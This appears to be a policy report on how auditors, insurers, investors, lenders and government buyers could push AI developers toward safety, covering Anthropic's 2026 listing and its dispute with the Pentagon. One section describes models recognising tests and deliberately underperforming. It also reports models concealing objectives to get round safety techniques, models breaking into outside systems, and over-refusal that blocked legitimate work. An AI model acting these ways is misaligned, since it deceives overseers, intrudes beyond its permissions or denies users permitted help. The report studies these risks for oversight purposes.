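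There is good evidence that auditors report more truthfully when the company they audit doesn't choose or pay them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Normally each factory hired its own pollution auditor, and auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

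The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the payment rule alone mattered. AI safeguards are also harder to re-measure than chimney smoke. Still, insurers could copy most of the experiment's arrangement by paying into a common fund that assigns auditors to developers. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent research on such payment models. They also propose an official body to inspect auditors and withdraw their accreditation, like the one the United States created for financial auditors after the Enron accounting scandal.

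### Box-ticking

A company can meet a standard and still be unsafe. Zeltser warns that documentation alone can satisfy some of the safety and society controls in the AIUC-1 standard. He also points out that the standard does not define an AI agent, so the company decides what to submit. It could have a simple customer service agent certified and leave out one that moves money. Zeltser advises buyers to find out exactly which agent, model versions, tools and data the audit covered.

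Competition can make this worse. Zeltser says that promises of a "fast and easy" audit have damaged the credibility of SOC 2, an older scheme for checking how companies protect data, and could do the same to AIUC-1. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own tests and widen an investigation when they find something worrying. They cite security testing, where specialists look for unexpected ways to break in instead of working through a checklist.

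Auditors need some common methods so that insurers can compare their results. But if every auditor used the same weak test, they would all miss the same problem. AIUC warns that relying on a few certifiers or methods could produce "correlated false confidence". An insurer could then face claims from many certified customers at once.

### Models that change after an audit

A certificate describes a system as it was when the auditor tested it. If a company replaces its model the day after a quarterly test, customers might use the new one for almost three months before anyone tests it independently. Even without changing the model, the company could make an old result misleading by loosening a filter, adding web access or giving an agent a new tool.

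Brundage and colleagues propose that certificates state the conditions they depend on and lapse automatically when they change. AIUC lists changes that should lead to a reassessment, including a new model, different safety settings and wider permissions. It prefers to retest only the affected parts when a company can show that the rest is unchanged.

Deciding which changes should suspend a certificate is hard. If every small adjustment did, developers would have to renew it constantly, but a loose rule would let important changes through. AIUC-1 gives a 10% change in test performance as one example of a change that should need internal approval. That threshold would be far too loose for a filter against biological weapons, because a fall from blocking 99% of dangerous requests to blocking 98% doubles the number that get through.

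An insurer can use the policy to require a developer to report changes. For example, the policy could require notice before the developer weakens a named safeguard, and suspend cover for the affected model until an auditor has tested it.

### Models that behave differently when tested

A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. Some models may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. If a model sandbagged on biology tests, auditors might conclude that it was harmless and that the filter hardly mattered. A user who got past the filter could then receive much more help than the tests had suggested.

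Car regulators had a similar problem with Volkswagen, whose diesel cars detected official emissions tests and polluted less during them. Researchers discovered the difference by measuring emissions on the road. AI auditors can likewise examine records of ordinary use, but this works poorly for biological weapons because few users try to make them, and waiting for a real case would be dangerous.

Auditors therefore need access to the model itself. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining its internal workings, or training a copy further to reveal abilities that may be hidden. They also want developers to promise not to look at auditors' questions or train on them. Secure computing systems could hide the questions from the developer and the model's secrets from the auditor, although tests of this method with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had used only small models that were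 not in commercial use.

Reading the model's written reasoning may help, but auditors can't rely on it. AIUC warns that these explanations may not match how the model reached its answer, and recommends records of what it did, such as which tools it used. These records work well for an AI agent that issues refunds, but they are less useful for a model that is hiding knowledge, because there may be no action to record.

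### Confidential findings

Better checks by insurers and buyers could leave the public knowing less. A developer might tell its insurer frankly about a weak filter and publish only that it had passed an audit. Journalists and rival researchers, who sometimes find problems that auditors miss, would have less information. If the insurer refused cover because of what it learned, the public might never find out.

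Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the developer's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, while outsiders get a summary or a redacted version. The auditor would state the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions, any reservations, and whether the developer had refused access to anything. If the developer had no good reason for refusing, the auditor could assume the worst. For the claim about biological weapons, a summary could disclose a serious gap in the filter without explaining how to exploit it.

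The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, lists companies with AIUC-1 certificates in a public register, so a buyer can check that a certificate is real. But the buyer can't tell from the register whether an unlisted company failed or never applied. Buyers and the public would learn more if the register also listed certificates that AIUC had refused or withdrawn.

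## Do investors and lenders reward or punish risk-taking by AI developers?

Shareholders mostly reward risk-taking by AI developers, because they share the gains and can lose no more than they invested. Lenders have more reason to object, but so far they seem to protect themselves with collateral and guarantees rather than by checking whether models are safe. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, buyers paid more than the company had planned to ask, even though it had warned them of a possible catastrophe.

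### Why shareholders accept risks that lenders refuse

Suppose a developer owes lenders $60 billion, due in a year, and has to choose between two plans. Under the careful plan, the company will certainly be worth $100 billion. Under the fast plan, it has an 80% chance of being worth $120 billion and a 20% chance of a disaster that leaves it worthless.

| Average outcome | Careful plan | Fast plan |
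|---|---|---|
| Value of the company | $100 billion | $96 billion |
| Lenders receive | $60 billion | $48 billion |
| Shareholders receive | $40 billion | $48 billion |

On average, the fast plan destroys $4 billion of value, but shareholders gain $8 billion because lenders lose $12 billion. Michael Jensen and William Meckling described this conflict between shareholders and lenders in a 1976 paper on the theory of the firm.

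Lenders who expected the fast plan would demand $75 billion instead of $60 billion, to make up for the one-in-five chance of getting nothing. Shareholders would then average only $36 billion and would prefer the careful plan. But a developer could borrow on the cheaper terms and then switch to the fast plan, so lenders write promises called covenants into the loan.

The figures in the table don't include harm to strangers that the company never has to pay for. But a lender that blocked the fast plan to protect its own money would also protect those strangers.

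Anthropic has few such cautious lenders. Mowshowitz reports that the company had raised $141 billion, and that most of a reported $80 billion loss came from revaluing notes as its share price rose. The noteholders could expect to receive shares, so they stood to gain from the company's growth much as shareholders did.

### Funds that own the whole market

Many of the largest shareholders are funds that own shares in nearly every listed company. An AI disaster that damaged the whole economy would cost them money on their other holdings, so they may have a reason to restrain a developer even when its other shareholders don't.

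For example, suppose that releasing a model early would add $50 billion to a developer's value, $45 billion of it at the expense of listed rivals. It would also add a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that wiped out the $1.5 trillion developer and a tenth of the $60 trillion value of all other listed companies. Investors who owned only the developer would gain $50 billion and lose an expected $1.5 billion, so they would want the early release. A fund with 5% of every company would gain only $250 million, because the rivals' losses would cancel most of the developer's gain, and would lose an expected $375 million.

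The fund's interests are still narrower than the public's. It doesn't count deaths or damaged homes except where they reduce companies' profits.

Some evidence from climate change suggests that such funds influence companies. José Azar and colleagues found in *The Big Three and Corporate Carbon Emissions Around the World* (2021) that companies' emissions tended to fall more when BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street owned more of their shares, though other pressures on the same companies may explain part of this correlation. Roberto Tallarita argues in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* that fund managers have weak reasons to use their influence this way. They owe duties to each fund separately, so they cannot freely sacrifice a technology fund's returns to help a fund that owns everything.

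The managers' voting records also give little reason to expect them to restrain AI developers. In the 2024 season, BlackRock supported about 4% of shareholders' environmental and social proposals, and Vanguard supported none in the United States. Index funds generally have to buy the companies in their index, so they can't threaten not to invest. No evidence has emerged that a diversified fund has made a frontier developer delay or restrict a model.

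### Due diligence before a share sale

Investors have the most bargaining power before they pay, and can use it to ask about incidents, testing and security. But they may also treat safeguards as a cost. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, calls rogue AI a real investment risk that could lead to lawsuits, tighter regulation and lost customers. He advises investors to look for disclosures about safety incidents and to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit revenue from the best models. He considers computing power and energy bigger hurdles for Anthropic than regulation.

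PitchBook (2026) scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0 before the filing and said the score could move to anywhere between 5.5 and 8.5 once the details were public. The open questions included whether the founders would keep control and whether Anthropic's trust would retain its status. The answers affect how safely the company is run, but an investor could find all of them without testing a model.

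Safety commitments may even lower a company's share price. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' interests against a wider purpose, the responsible development of AI. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this could make some investors discount the stock.

#### The New York City pension funds

In October, before Anthropic's listing, New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, tried to use investors' bargaining power by asking the company to pause its share sale until it had dealt with concerns about safety and governance. He oversees pension funds that held $330 billion at the end of August, according to 金融界's *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官，要求充分解决AI安全与治理问题前暂停IPO* (2026). He warned that a catastrophic incident after the listing could lower the share price.

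New York City had less than $10 million invested in Anthropic, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：纽约市主计长敦促Anthropic暂停推进IPO*, so it had little to withdraw. Al Bayan's *المراقب المالي لنيويورك يحذر من إضعاف حقوق المساهمين في طرح «أنثروبيك»* (2026) reported that Levine, the city's comptroller, repeated his warning on November 2 and objected to weak shareholder rights. Anthropic priced its shares on November 18.

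Levine's letter is unlikely to be the reason Anthropic gave METR, an outside evaluator, "employee-level access" to assess the risks from its models. 金融界 reports that the company announced the access on October 15, a day before Levine publicised the letter, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed outside auditors in September.

A larger group of investors had already tried something similar with SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. In May, Levine, DiNapoli and Frost (2026) wrote *Letter to SpaceX re* on behalf of pension funds with more than $1 trillion. They objected to Elon Musk's voting control and to a rule sending shareholders' claims to private arbitration, according to the Miami Herald. SpaceX raised $75 billion the next month, CBS News reports.

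A developer can easily replace an investor who insists on conditions when others want to buy. Demand for Anthropic's shares was strong, and the company set aside up to 20% of them for individual investors, according to Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*. Few individuals could investigate a frontier model themselves.

### Votes and board seats

Shareholders can usually vote on directors. In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that the founders and the trust hold nearly all of this power at Anthropic, and that the prospectus says public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

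The founders' control of Anthropic could last for decades. Their single controlling share lapses only after the company that holds it has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. If a majority of them can't agree on how to vote, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of public shareholders. Anthropic's big business partners, including Amazon and Google, mainly hold non-voting shares.

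The trust could still replace directors who neglected safety. Its trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

This structure prevents shareholders from forcing out cautious managers to get faster growth, or from forcing managers to be cautious. Whether it makes Anthropic safer therefore depends on the founders and trustees.

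Investors don't seem to penalise companies for share structures that give founders extra votes. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 41% of US listings in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class have trailed by 2.4 points. Founders of the most promising companies can probably demand more control, so the extra votes may not have caused the better returns.

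Delaware law gives shareholders of public benefit corporations such as Anthropic an unusual right to sue directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit. If the company is listed, the shareholders suing must hold at least 2% of its shares, or $2 million worth if that is less. But directors generally win if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and made a decision that a sensible person could defend.

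Investors can also have influence without votes. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid. Microsoft and other investors pressed for his return, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The investors used their influence to restore the management they had backed, although the staff may have mattered more, and the board had not accused Altman of building an unsafe model.

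### Shareholder resolutions

Shareholders can also propose resolutions at a company's annual meeting. In the United States most of these are only advisory, so a board may ignore one that passes.

Shareholder resolutions on AI have won substantial support at large technology companies. In 2024 about 37.5% of votes at Apple and 43% at Netflix backed requests for reports on how the companies used AI and what ethical guidelines they followed. That December about 36% of votes at Microsoft supported a report on the sources of its training data. None of the three passed. They dealt mainly with issues such as workers' rights, privacy and copyright, so the results are weak evidence of how investors would vote on a proposal to delay a dangerous model.

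A shareholder resolution can have an effect without winning a majority, because boards dislike public opposition from a third of their investors. At Anthropic, though, the founders could defeat a safety proposal even if every public shareholder supported it.

Levine is also pressing other AI companies as an investor. *NYC Comptroller on corporate stewardship escalation, Israel bonds re-entry* (2026) reports that he asked Palantir for an independent human rights inquiry.

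### Loans, covenants and credit ratings

A typical covenant limits further borrowing or requires a minimum level of earnings. If the company breaks it, the lender can demand early repayment or new terms. Greg Nini, David Smith and Amir Sufi found in *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value* (2012) that after breaking a covenant, companies cut investment and acquisitions and were more likely to replace their chief executives. Lenders can therefore change how a company behaves, but financial covenants don't warn them of an accident that has not yet cost the company money.

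A lender could add a covenant requiring outside safety tests before each model release, but no publicly known AI loan appears to contain one. The closest precedent is the sustainability-linked loan, whose interest rate changes if the borrower misses a target, such as one for carbon emissions. The change is usually less than 0.1 percentage points. On a $10 billion loan, an increase of 0.05 points would cost a developer $5 million a year, too little to influence the release of an important model.

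Much AI borrowing pays for chips and data centres, and lenders rely on those assets for repayment. Rolfes told Morningstar that cloud companies are lending to the developers that buy their services, with chips as collateral, and that Nvidia is backing large debts for OpenAI. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* mentions a reported chip lease of about $36 billion that would stay off Anthropic's balance sheet.

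Suppose a developer borrows $10 billion against chips worth $14 billion. If the developer fails because of an accident it caused, the lender might sell the chips to a rival for $8.4 billion and lose $1.6 billion. If the accident leads governments to halt AI development everywhere, the chips might sell for only $2.8 billion, and the lender would lose $7.2 billion. Collateral therefore makes lenders care less about an accident that ruins one company than about one that stops the industry. If Nvidia has guaranteed the loan, it bears most of the loss in either case.

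In October 2025, investors bought about $27 billion of bonds to pay for a Meta data centre in Louisiana. The rating agency S&P rated the bonds A+, largely because Meta had agreed to lease the site and guaranteed part of its value. Those protections depend on Meta's ability to pay rather than on what its models do.

Rating agencies estimate the chance that a borrower won't repay, so they consider an accident if it threatens the borrower's finances. Moody's lowered its outlook for the credit bureau Equifax in May 2019 because of a huge data breach two years earlier. A lower outlook can raise borrowing costs and give other companies a reason to improve their security, but it comes too late to prevent the accident that prompted it.

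### Anthropic's prospectus as a warning

US law gives companies strong reasons to tell investors about risks before selling them shares. Chakravorti (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that 69,800 of the 240,000 words in Anthropic's prospectus are about risk. In the prospectus, the company warns about existential risks and says that delaying releases for safety may hurt its position.

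Nolan reports that Anthropic admits its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that it may become less able to measure how well they follow human intentions. The company also admits that its most capable models have shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone develop chemical or biological weapons, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

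#### What investors can sue over

Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the prospectus contained an important false statement, or left out a fact that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks selling the shares are also liable unless they can show that they investigated properly, so the banks have a strong reason to check the company's claims.

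If investors who paid $83 for Anthropic's shares learned that the company had hidden a serious incident, and the price fell to $50, they could sue for $33 a share, or about $32 billion across the offering. Anthropic could reduce that amount by showing that part of the fall had another cause. Investors' lawsuits therefore give a company a much stronger reason to tell the truth about information that affects its share price than SB 53's fines of up to $1 million do.

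But the damages would go to investors who had paid too much for their shares, not to the victims of the incident. Chakravorti objects that the prospectus covers the losses AI could cause shareholders but not the harm Anthropic's products could do to everyone else. He proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement" to cover that harm.

#### Why the wording is so careful

Anthropic's staff speak more bluntly elsewhere. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the decade, according to The State of AI. Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%, Nolan reports.

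Anthropic's prospectus instead says that "concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers". Mowshowitz complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that the company plays down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Legal caution probably explains some of this. Investors could later argue that Anthropic had no reasonable basis for a figure of 10%, but nobody can dispute that people have raised concerns. Staff can speak more freely outside a prospectus, because investors suing over an ordinary public statement usually have to prove that the speaker knew it was false or was reckless about the truth.

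Even so, the company warns, in a passage Chakravorti quotes, that what it says about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". This legal risk could discourage staff from speaking openly, which would leave the public less informed.

#### What a warning changes

Warning investors about a danger protects a company because investors who knew about the danger can't easily claim they were misled. But the warning has to be up to date. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook for warning that others could misuse its users' data when, the investors alleged, Facebook already knew that Cambridge Analytica had done so. Anthropic avoids this mistake by saying that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", according to ABC News.

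Anthropic met its legal duty by describing the weakness in its safeguards, which prospectus law did not require it to fix. The filing may make caution slightly easier. If Anthropic delayed a model for safety reasons and its shares fell, it could point out that it had told investors this might happen. But Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic won't slow down on its own, because it thinks any slowdown has to apply to the whole industry.

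Investors can't yet compare this with OpenAI's account of its risks. OpenAI, which investors had valued at $852 billion, said in June that it had submitted a confidential draft prospectus (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, 2026). It had not decided when to list (Wehner, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, 2026). OpenAI does not appear to have published a prospectus by early December.

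### Lawsuits against directors

Shareholders can also sue directors on the company's behalf for ignoring a serious danger. Delaware courts require directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor risks that are central to the business, and model safety would probably be one of those risks at a frontier developer. This duty could lead boards to ask for regular safety reports. It wouldn't make them choose the safest option, because directors who set up a genuine monitoring system and then make a bad decision are usually protected from liability.

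Boeing's directors faced such a case after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. They settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid, and Boeing agreed to appoint another director with aviation safety experience.

Directors' insurers could demand changes like these before an accident. But when Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people in the industry for *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010), they found that insurers did very little to monitor companies or improve their governance after selling a policy. Competition was part of the reason, as it was in cyber insurance.

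### How markets have responded

Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78 (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026). They opened 34% above the offer price on November 19 (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026). They closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, on a day when US share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). The closing price valued the company at $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, 2026). The valuation of $1.5 trillion at the offer price is higher because it also counts shares that Anthropic may issue later.

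The warnings didn't keep investors away, but investors might have paid more without them. The company had earlier hoped for a valuation of $2 trillion, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*, though slower growth, rather than the warnings, could explain the shortfall. Mowshowitz reports that prediction markets lowered their estimate of Anthropic's value by about 4% after disappointing third-quarter revenue figures, but there is no similar figure for news about safety.

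A share price can hardly reflect the risk of human extinction. An investor who believed Amodei's estimate of that risk could sell Anthropic shares and buy government bonds, but the bonds would be worthless in the same disaster. Selling would protect the investor only from smaller accidents that hurt Anthropic more than other companies. Investors could therefore believe the danger is real and still pay a high price for the shares.

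No published study appears to have measured how a frontier developer's shares or bonds respond to a safety incident. OpenAI had no listed shares when its models broke into Hugging Face or the Medicare portal, and Anthropic's had traded for only about two weeks by early December. Shares in Microsoft or Google are a poor substitute because those companies have many other businesses.

Cyberattacks offer a rough comparison. Shinichi Kamiya and colleagues found in *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?* (2018) that attacks hurt companies when hackers took customers' financial information but had little effect otherwise. Investors seem to respond to harm that will cost the company money. CrowdStrike's shares fell 11% on the day of its faulty update and kept falling for two weeks, but had recovered fully by early 2025.

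Investors can also punish a company for seeming to fall behind. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in one day in February 2023, after an advertisement for its chatbot Bard contained a factual mistake that hurt nobody. Investors worried that Google was losing to Microsoft. A manager who wanted to avoid another such fall might have concluded that Google should release better models sooner.

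Companies preparing to go public have a reason to please customers, but they don't always weaken safeguards to do so. In September, Anthropic said its new models would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Some of those interruptions had blocked legitimate work, so removing them may have reduced safety only slightly. OpenAI was also considering a listing, yet it warned customers that its new safeguards might block legitimate tasks.

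## Can large buyers demand more safety than the law does?

Large buyers can demand more safety than the law does, and some do, but mostly to protect their own data and operations. The US military's cybersecurity programme for its suppliers is the best test of whether a buyer should check suppliers' promises or trust them. But the military has also used its power as a buyer to try to make Anthropic drop two restrictions on the use of its models.

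### How a purchase becomes a constraint

A buyer can set conditions before it signs a contract, check on the supplier during the work, and claim compensation or end the contract if something goes wrong.

| Contract term | What the buyer gets | What can weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry requirement | Proof of certain safeguards before a supplier can win the contract | Suppliers may certify themselves |
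| Warranty | A promise that a statement about the product is true | Damages usually have a cap |
| Audit right | Access to the supplier's records, staff or premises | Few buyers have the skill or time to use it |
| Incident notice | A deadline for the supplier to report a failure or break-in | The supplier has to notice the incident first |
| Indemnity | Payment if the product causes certain losses | It covers only the losses it names |
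| Termination | A right to leave and take the data elsewhere | The buyer may have no substitute ready |

Before Anthropic could work for the US military, officials vetted it for 18 months and gave it a Top Secret clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The military and its cloud suppliers also test each new version of Claude themselves before approving it. California's SB 53 requires no such vetting or testing before a developer releases a model to the public.

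### When a buyer has leverage

A developer will accept an expensive condition only if refusing would cost it more. If a safety measure costs $150 million a year and the developer keeps half of each extra dollar of sales as profit, the measure pays for itself only if the developer expects refusal to lose it at least $300 million in sales a year. That is about 0.9% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the first half of 2026. A bank that spends $30 million a year on Claude couldn't force the change alone, but ten such banks could if they made the same demand and were certain to leave if refused. If the developer saw only a one-in-five chance of their leaving, customers spending a total of $1.5 billion a year would have to make the demand.

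Conditions that a developer can meet at little expense are much easier to win. For example, even a medium-sized buyer might get a developer to agree to tell customers about incidents within three days.

The Pentagon's direct purchases were a small part of Anthropic's business. Its July 2025 agreement with the company was worth up to $200 million over two years, and $100 million a year is about 0.3% of Anthropic's 2026 revenue. But many other companies use Claude in their work for the military. When the government tried to stop all of them from dealing with Anthropic, the company told a court it could lose "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. A loss of $3 billion would be about 9% of its revenue that year.

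Even a buyer as large as the Pentagon can take months to change AI suppliers, so a buyer's threat to leave is more credible if it already has a second supplier. In early March 2026 the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems. *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) described reports that US forces were still using it in the war with Iran that month. By September 10, about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for military research, told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake.

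### CMMC, the military's test of outside checks

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is meant to stop spies from stealing military information from the Pentagon's suppliers. In 2018, for example, Chinese hackers reportedly took 614 gigabytes of data about submarine warfare from a Navy contractor. The programme was not designed for AI, but it is a useful comparison because the Pentagon kept the main security requirements and changed who checks them.

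#### What self-assessment missed

Since the end of 2017, suppliers that hold sensitive but unclassified military information have had to meet 110 security requirements, such as encrypting data and asking for a second proof of identity at login. For years they mostly judged for themselves whether they complied. From late 2020 they also had to give the government a compliance score between −203 and 110.

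The Pentagon's inspector general reported in 2019 that contractors it had visited did not consistently meet security requirements. Some had weak passwords or lacked multifactor authentication. A 2023 review by the same office drew on five audits and found that Pentagon officials had repeatedly failed to verify what contractors told them. The inspectors did not choose contractors at random, so their findings can't be used to estimate what share of all suppliers fell short.

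MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, gave itself a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired told it that the true score was −142. The company did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. It paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle the case.

#### The move to outside assessors

CMMC has three levels, and the contract determines which one a supplier needs.

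| Level | Security requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 basic ones | The supplier, every year |
| 2 | 110 | The supplier or an outside assessor, every three years |
| 3 | The same 110, plus 24 stricter ones | An outside assessor, then the government, every three years |

At every level, a senior person at the company must also confirm each year that it still complies. A supplier that scores at least 88 out of 110 at level 2 can win a contract with certain gaps remaining, but it must fix them within 180 days.

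The Pentagon began putting CMMC requirements into contracts on November 10, 2025, starting mainly with self-assessments. Under its timetable, contracts that need outside level 2 assessments would routinely require them from November 10, 2026. Level 3 follows a year later, and the programme should cover nearly all relevant contracts by November 2028.

The Pentagon estimated that an outside level 2 assessment would cost a small company about $105,000 over three years, compared with $37,000 for a self-assessment. Neither figure includes the cost of the security itself, because the Pentagon assumes that suppliers already meet the requirements. A small machine shop that had never met them could face a far larger bill, and might stop selling to the military.

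There may also be too few assessors. The Pentagon expects about 118,000 companies to need an outside level 2 assessment, but fewer than 100 firms could carry one out when the programme entered contracts in 2025, which is more than 1,000 companies per firm. Suppliers choose and pay their assessors, as AI companies do under most audit standards, although an assessor can't assess a company it has recently advised.

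#### The penalty for a false answer

Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly cheats the government, for example by reporting a false security score, can owe three times the government's losses, plus a penalty of more than $14,000 for each false claim. If each monthly invoice counted as a false claim, three years of invoices would add about $500,000. Whistleblowers who sue on the government's behalf usually receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered, so a company's own engineers have a reason to report a false score.

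The defence company Raytheon and Nightwing, which bought one of its businesses, paid $8.4 million in May 2025 to settle claims about poor cybersecurity under the False Claims Act. Georgia Tech's research arm paid $875,000 that September after the government accused it of submitting a false cybersecurity score. The Act could also apply to an AI developer that lied about a safeguard in a federal contract, as long as the safeguard mattered to the government's decision to pay. Whistleblowers can receive a share of the money recovered under the Act, but SB 53 offers them no share of its fines.

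#### Whether breaches have fallen

No published study appears to show that CMMC has reduced breaches. Under the Pentagon's timetable, outside assessments became a standard condition less than a month ago, and better monitoring could at first increase reported breaches because suppliers would notice more of them. The evidence so far indicates that companies' own scores can be badly wrong and that outside checks find gaps, but not how much theft those checks prevent.

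In the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress required the Pentagon to develop security standards for companies that supply it with AI, and said these could build on its existing scheme for contractors, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Such standards could make it harder for a foreign government or criminal group to steal a frontier model and remove its safeguards, but they wouldn't show whether the model was dangerous while its developer controlled it.

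### What federal AI purchasing rules require

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets purchasing policy for US agencies, issued memorandum M-25-22 in April 2025. It requires agencies to avoid depending on one AI supplier, to keep control of their data, and to write testing and monitoring into contracts. Suppliers can't use an agency's non-public data to train commercial models unless the agency consents. A companion memorandum, M-25-21, requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its likely effects and keep humans in charge. AI counts as high-impact if it could significantly affect people's rights or safety, for example by helping to decide who receives benefits.

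Memorandum M-26-04, from December 2025, carries out an order by President Trump against "woke AI". Agencies may buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Suppliers must provide basic documents about the model, an acceptable use policy, and a way for users to report bad answers. If an agency ends a contract because the supplier broke these rules, Trump's order lets the agency charge the supplier the cost of shutting the system down.

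The General Services Administration's October 2026 clause gives buyers stronger ways to check a model, including the right to test a replacement before relying on it. But GSA's first draft, published in March, would also have required suppliers to allow any lawful government use, a demand the Pentagon had made of Anthropic.

These rules hardly address catastrophic risk. Neither of OMB's purchasing memoranda requires an agency to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or could escape its developer's control. The rules for high-impact AI depend on how the agency itself uses a model. They would apply if it used one to run a dam, but the risk that a criminal might misuse the same model elsewhere would not trigger them. They also exempt national security systems, where some of the most dangerous uses are likely to be. A GSA buyer could choose to use its testing rights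 to look for abilities that might cause a catastrophe.

### What banks have to check

Banks have less freedom to trust their suppliers, because financial regulators hold them responsible for failures in services they buy. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 17, 2025. If a supplier's technology supports a critical or important function, the contract must let the bank, its auditors and its regulator inspect the supplier. The bank also needs a plan for leaving the supplier. Several banks can share one audit, and its cost, when a supplier is too large for any of them to examine alone.

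A bank that uses a model to detect fraud would probably need all these rights, while one that uses it to draft advertisements might not. Many banks buy models through a cloud company. Their contract is then with that company, so they may have trouble getting their own auditors into the developer's offices.

European supervisors can also inspect a few suppliers directly. Their first list of these suppliers, published in November 2025, named 19 companies on which the financial system depends. It included Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

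American regulators issued joint guidance in 2023 that asks banks to investigate suppliers, negotiate audit rights and monitor performance. The guidance is not binding law, but bank examiners use it. A separate rule requires suppliers to tell banks quickly about computer incidents that disrupt the suppliers' services for four hours or more. That rule would not require a developer to tell its bank customers about a theft of model weights that did not interrupt the service.

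### Liability caps and uncapped indemnities

Most businesses have to accept something close to the supplier's standard contract. TermScout, a company that rates contracts, found that 88% of AI suppliers capped their own liability, while only 38% capped the customer's. A typical cap is the amount the customer paid over the previous year.

Sellers reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes uncapped indemnities, which are an exception to this pattern, but an uncapped indemnity can still cover only a narrow set of claims. Under its standard commercial terms, Anthropic promises to defend customers against claims that its models' output infringes copyright or similar rights. A retailer might pay $5 million a year for a model under a contract that includes this kind of indemnity and caps the developer's other liability at one year's fees. If an author won $40 million from the retailer because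 the model's output infringed copyright, the developer would pay all of it. If the model shut down the retailer's warehouses and cost it $40 million in sales, the developer would owe at most $5 million.

These terms give a developer a strong reason to avoid copyright claims, especially since one ruling could affect thousands of customers at once, but much less reason to prevent accidents. Customers may get better terms when a developer is in trouble. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its conflict with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections. Customers worried about that conflict would probably ask for a guarantee of continued service before asking for safety tests.

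### Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon AI contract.

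#### Each side's reasons

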